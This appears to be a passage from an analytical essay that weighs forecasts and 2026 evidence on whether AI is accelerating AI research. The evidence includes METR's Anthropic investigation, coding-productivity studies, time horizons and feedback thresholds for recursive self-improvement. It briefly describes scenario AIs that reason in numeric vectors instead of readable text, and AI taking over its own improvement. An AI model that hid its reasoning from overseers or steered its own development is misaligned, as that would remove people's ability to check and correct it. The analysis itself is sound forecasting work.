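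Dean explains why a company cannot simply run each copy of a model faster. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, but when it serves hundreds of copies at once, they share each read. In his example, a group of 1,000 specialised servers can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times faster therefore cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440 and total output by a factor of about 15. Near the top of this range, extra speed is far more expensive than in Hanson's em economy, where doubling a copy's speed costs about as much as adding a second copy.

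His projections also differ slightly from the story. For the third quarter of 2027, he gives 500,000 copies running at 360 tokens a second, about 27 times human speed by the scenario's measure. That is 13.5 million researcher-years a year, close to the story's 15 million, but from more copies that each think about half as fast. If the lower speed is right, a subjective year takes about two weeks instead of one.

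Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures describe whole fleets of chips. We can infer little from them about how fast any single mind runs, because the extra capacity could run many more copies at the old speed.

Even an accurate measure of how fast an AI produces text leaves out the time it spends waiting. If a programming task takes a person eight hours, an AI that solves it with 384,000 tokens at 400 tokens a second finishes in 16 minutes, which is 30 times as fast. If the AI also has to wait half an hour for a test to run, it is only about ten times as fast.

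Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman programmer as one that completes tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, which doesn't require it to write or think 30 times as fast. But AI 2027 uses 30 for both thinking speed and working speed. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies think at 30 times human speed, and the scenario equates them with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Four copies apparently do the work of one of these sped-up programmers, with no loss of speed from waiting or mistakes.

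Text speed would also greatly understate how much models think if they stopped thinking in text. From March 2027, the AIs in the story pass long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of words. Each list might carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. The forecasters say that companies had not yet done this in their leading models at the time of writing, and that the first AIs to automate research might still reason mostly in English.

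### What the forecasters changed

The forecasters have since moved most of their dates later. According to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland revised the model behind the dates in May 2025 after outside feedback, and the group replaced it with a new one that December. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, AI Futures Project wrote that 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, and that the authors' median dates were already somewhat later.

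Filan (2026) asked Lifland for the latest figures in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at essentially all mental work had moved from 2028 to 2030, though he still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was 2035. He warned that these figures predated some of the advances of 2026 and that his dates might move earlier again.

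The change in the predicted length of takeoff matters more for the doubling argument. In the 2025 forecast, the median time from superhuman programmers to superintelligence was about a year. Lifland now estimates two years from automated programmers, a somewhat easier milestone, with about a 20% chance that takeoff lasts ten years or more.

He also thinks a fast takeoff would probably come from research taste, and that the most important unknown is how quickly this skill improves as AIs become generally more capable. He told Filan that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. As one test, he suggested asking AIs to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, which would measure how well they choose experiments, regardless of how fast they think.

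## What AI laboratories' records show in 2026

The forecasters had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research. By late 2026 there was some evidence to compare with their guesses, most of it from the AI companies. Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and AI help was probably the main reason. But laboratories had increased the amount of work they gave to AI far more than twofold, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each doubling takes a fixed amount of machine work.

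### From agent-hours to researcher-years

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, found no public data on the share itself. The share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%, and growth from such a low base may have little effect at first. If AI agents did 1% as much research work as people, a hundredfold increase in the agents' work would only about double the total.

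Counts of agents are no easier to interpret. If a laboratory keeps 30,000 agents running all year, at 8,760 hours each, they run for about 263 million hours in total. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so it would take about 131,000 employees to work that many hours.

That is not equivalent to 131,000 researcher-years, because people have to assign the work and check it. If every ten agent-hours required one hour of a person's attention, the laboratory would need about 13,000 full-time supervisors. Some runs also fail, and people have to identify them.

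The agents' skills are uneven too. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. A laboratory still has to wait for humans to do the complex debugging, however much optimisation work its agents can do.

The count could also be too low, because an agent writes much faster than a person while it is running. Without records of how much useful work the agents finish, we can't tell which error is larger.

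### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate the share Claude led.

Even if the rating is right, this share alone cannot explain a doubling of the pace. Suppose research needs all of its parts, and the 26% that Claude leads now takes no time. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research as a whole goes about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

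This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Anthropic has met the same problem in programming, where Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the number of lines of code each engineer at the company merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

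Anthropic also tested something closer to research taste, the skill that Lifland thought most important for a fast takeoff, by comparing decisions made by its researchers with decisions made by Claude. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is progress, but a win rate does not measure how much better the winning decisions were or how much time they saved.

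Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating in a survey published with Mythos Preview that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, pointing to its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In METR's survey of technical workers in general, respondents reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

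### From code to finished software

Two large studies outside the laboratories help explain why a lot more machine work can produce only a little more output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The company put no limit on how much its engineers could use AI coding tools.

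It reached the goal after ten months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They are cautious about the exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% to 18%, and one result was not statistically significant.

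Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. On average, each doubling of spending came with about 13% more pull requests. Some of the money may have bought larger or better changes, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

Checking the code became harder as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of those reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss slower damage.

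*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work from code changes to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, up to agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of finished versions they released rose by only 30%.

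Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. Most had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25. If the two counted equally at the start, as in the earlier examples of thinking and computation, even unlimited AI output would raise the final result by only about 26%.

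AI research might not be as limited. A laboratory can benefit from a better training method without publishing an app or attracting users, and it can automate more of the checking by running tests. But it still needs experiments to find out whether the method works. These studies are strong evidence against treating code as a measure of research progress, but weaker evidence about how much faster research could go.

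### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with subjective time because both describe an AI's work in human hours. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. According to the definition Twyman quotes in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

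METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year. Mythos Preview later had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR said was near the upper end of what its test could measure.

Two models can both have a time horizon of 16 hours even if one finishes a task that takes a person 16 hours in twenty minutes and the other takes two days. The horizon therefore does not measure how long a model runs or how much faster than a person it works. New chips that ran a model twice as fast would double its speed-up factor but leave its time horizon unchanged. The horizon also does not show how many copies are running or how much computation each one uses.

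The 50% horizon measures task difficulty by how long the work takes humans. It is still relevant to the doubling argument, because agents that can handle longer tasks need less human direction and can work through longer chains of dependent steps. But success half the time is a low standard for a chain. If a project consisted of ten tasks in a row, each at the 50% horizon, and nobody corrected any mistakes, an agent would finish it about once in a thousand attempts.

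To calculate subjective time, we would also need to know how long the agent took and how much of its work was usable. Growing time horizons therefore show that AI can do harder work, but not how many subjective years of work it takes to double computing power.

### Public models and the rate of doubling

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, comes closer to measuring results. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. It rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. The public record therefore shows fast and fairly steady growth, with no clear acceleration after 2024.

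Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its effective compute doubles. At that rate, a rise of 14 to 16 points a year is equivalent to one doubling every three and a half to four months.

Only part of this comes from better software. If training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year, as it has since 2010, and software efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. By the same conversion, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, which is close to what happened. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles every seven or eight months.

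The index covers only models that outsiders can test. Companies use newer, unreleased models for their own research, so the index can miss acceleration inside those companies.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal test scores, data on training and computing, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 members of staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's main results from autumn 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving.)

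Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to its own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives METR's guess for AI's share as about 80%. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without the extra AI help would be about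 1.2 times as fast as before. The extra help would then be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7.

The effect on software alone may be larger. If Anthropic's training computation kept growing 4.5-fold a year while overall progress sped up 1.9-fold, software efficiency would have to double about every two and a half months instead of every seven or eight. This rough calculation applies industry averages to one company and counts better training data as software.

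A threefold shortening of the doubling time would be large, but much smaller than the hundredfold growth in coding work at OpenAI. The two figures come from different companies, so they can't be used to calculate D. Still, if progress rose in proportion to the hours agents worked, it should have accelerated far more than anyone has measured.

These results are better evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders cannot check most of them. Anthropic supplied the data and could remove anything from the published report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR changed its mind several times about what might hold up further progress as more data came in. In the end it saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but it was not confident.

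Anthropic's own assessments had been more cautious earlier in the year. In its July safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that it fell short of the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. By September, according to Mowshowitz, the report for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. After METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

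The result surprised some forecasters. Greenblatt, who helped devise the thought experiment about the slow company, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Research can go twice as fast without starting a runaway process. Companies were adding chips, staff and agents throughout 2026, and the pace might fall back if they stopped.

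Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, follows from their assumption that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. That makes the returns parameter r equal to 1, so each index point makes further progress about 15% harder, which AI must at least offset. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In the simplest version of the model, with staff and chips fixed, each index point would take about 6% longer than the last.

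Small changes in these inputs can reverse the result. If AI made staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. But if the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The gain per point seems to have been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the current strength of the feedback.

The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. If software efficiency was growing that fast while training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, the index should have been rising by about 25 points a year instead of 14 to 16.

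In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both calculations suggest that the process was not yet self-sustaining, but Naam's is the more sceptical.

Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement takes more resources than the last, and that progress had shown no sign of accelerating. The last argument was reasonable given the public models he could see, but METR's results from Anthropic have weakened it considerably. The other two still hold. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before. These rising requirements slow the feedback, but they stop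 it only if r falls far enough.

Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Moravec's 1999 equation for humans and computers working together gives a similar answer. In that model, the limit point comes one human doubling time after the pace has doubled, which is less than a year for software that doubles every seven or eight months. But Moravec assumed that improvements never get harder to find, and there is no limit point if r is 1 or less.

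The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is also optimistic about the speed of progress, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. In both fields, a system has an advantage if it can try a huge number of ideas without getting tired. The comparison is weakest where AI research depends on experiments. A program can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new way to train large models may take weeks on expensive chips.

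Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* describes three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thought unlikely because it had seen no flattening so far. AI might keep making research more efficient while people set the direction of the research, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over the whole process of improving itself. In June 2026, Anthropic thought it was on the second path.

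Acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test automatically. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting as much better at work whose results are harder to check.

They also describe how such a process could start quickly and then slow down. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation that part needs, training would still need half as much computation as before, so efficiency could only double. Progress would look explosive while AI was improving that part, then slow sharply unless AI learned to improve the other.

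Better data from the companies could narrow these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from around Thanksgiving 2026, it published a record of how well its models predict text after their initial training and asked other companies to do the same.
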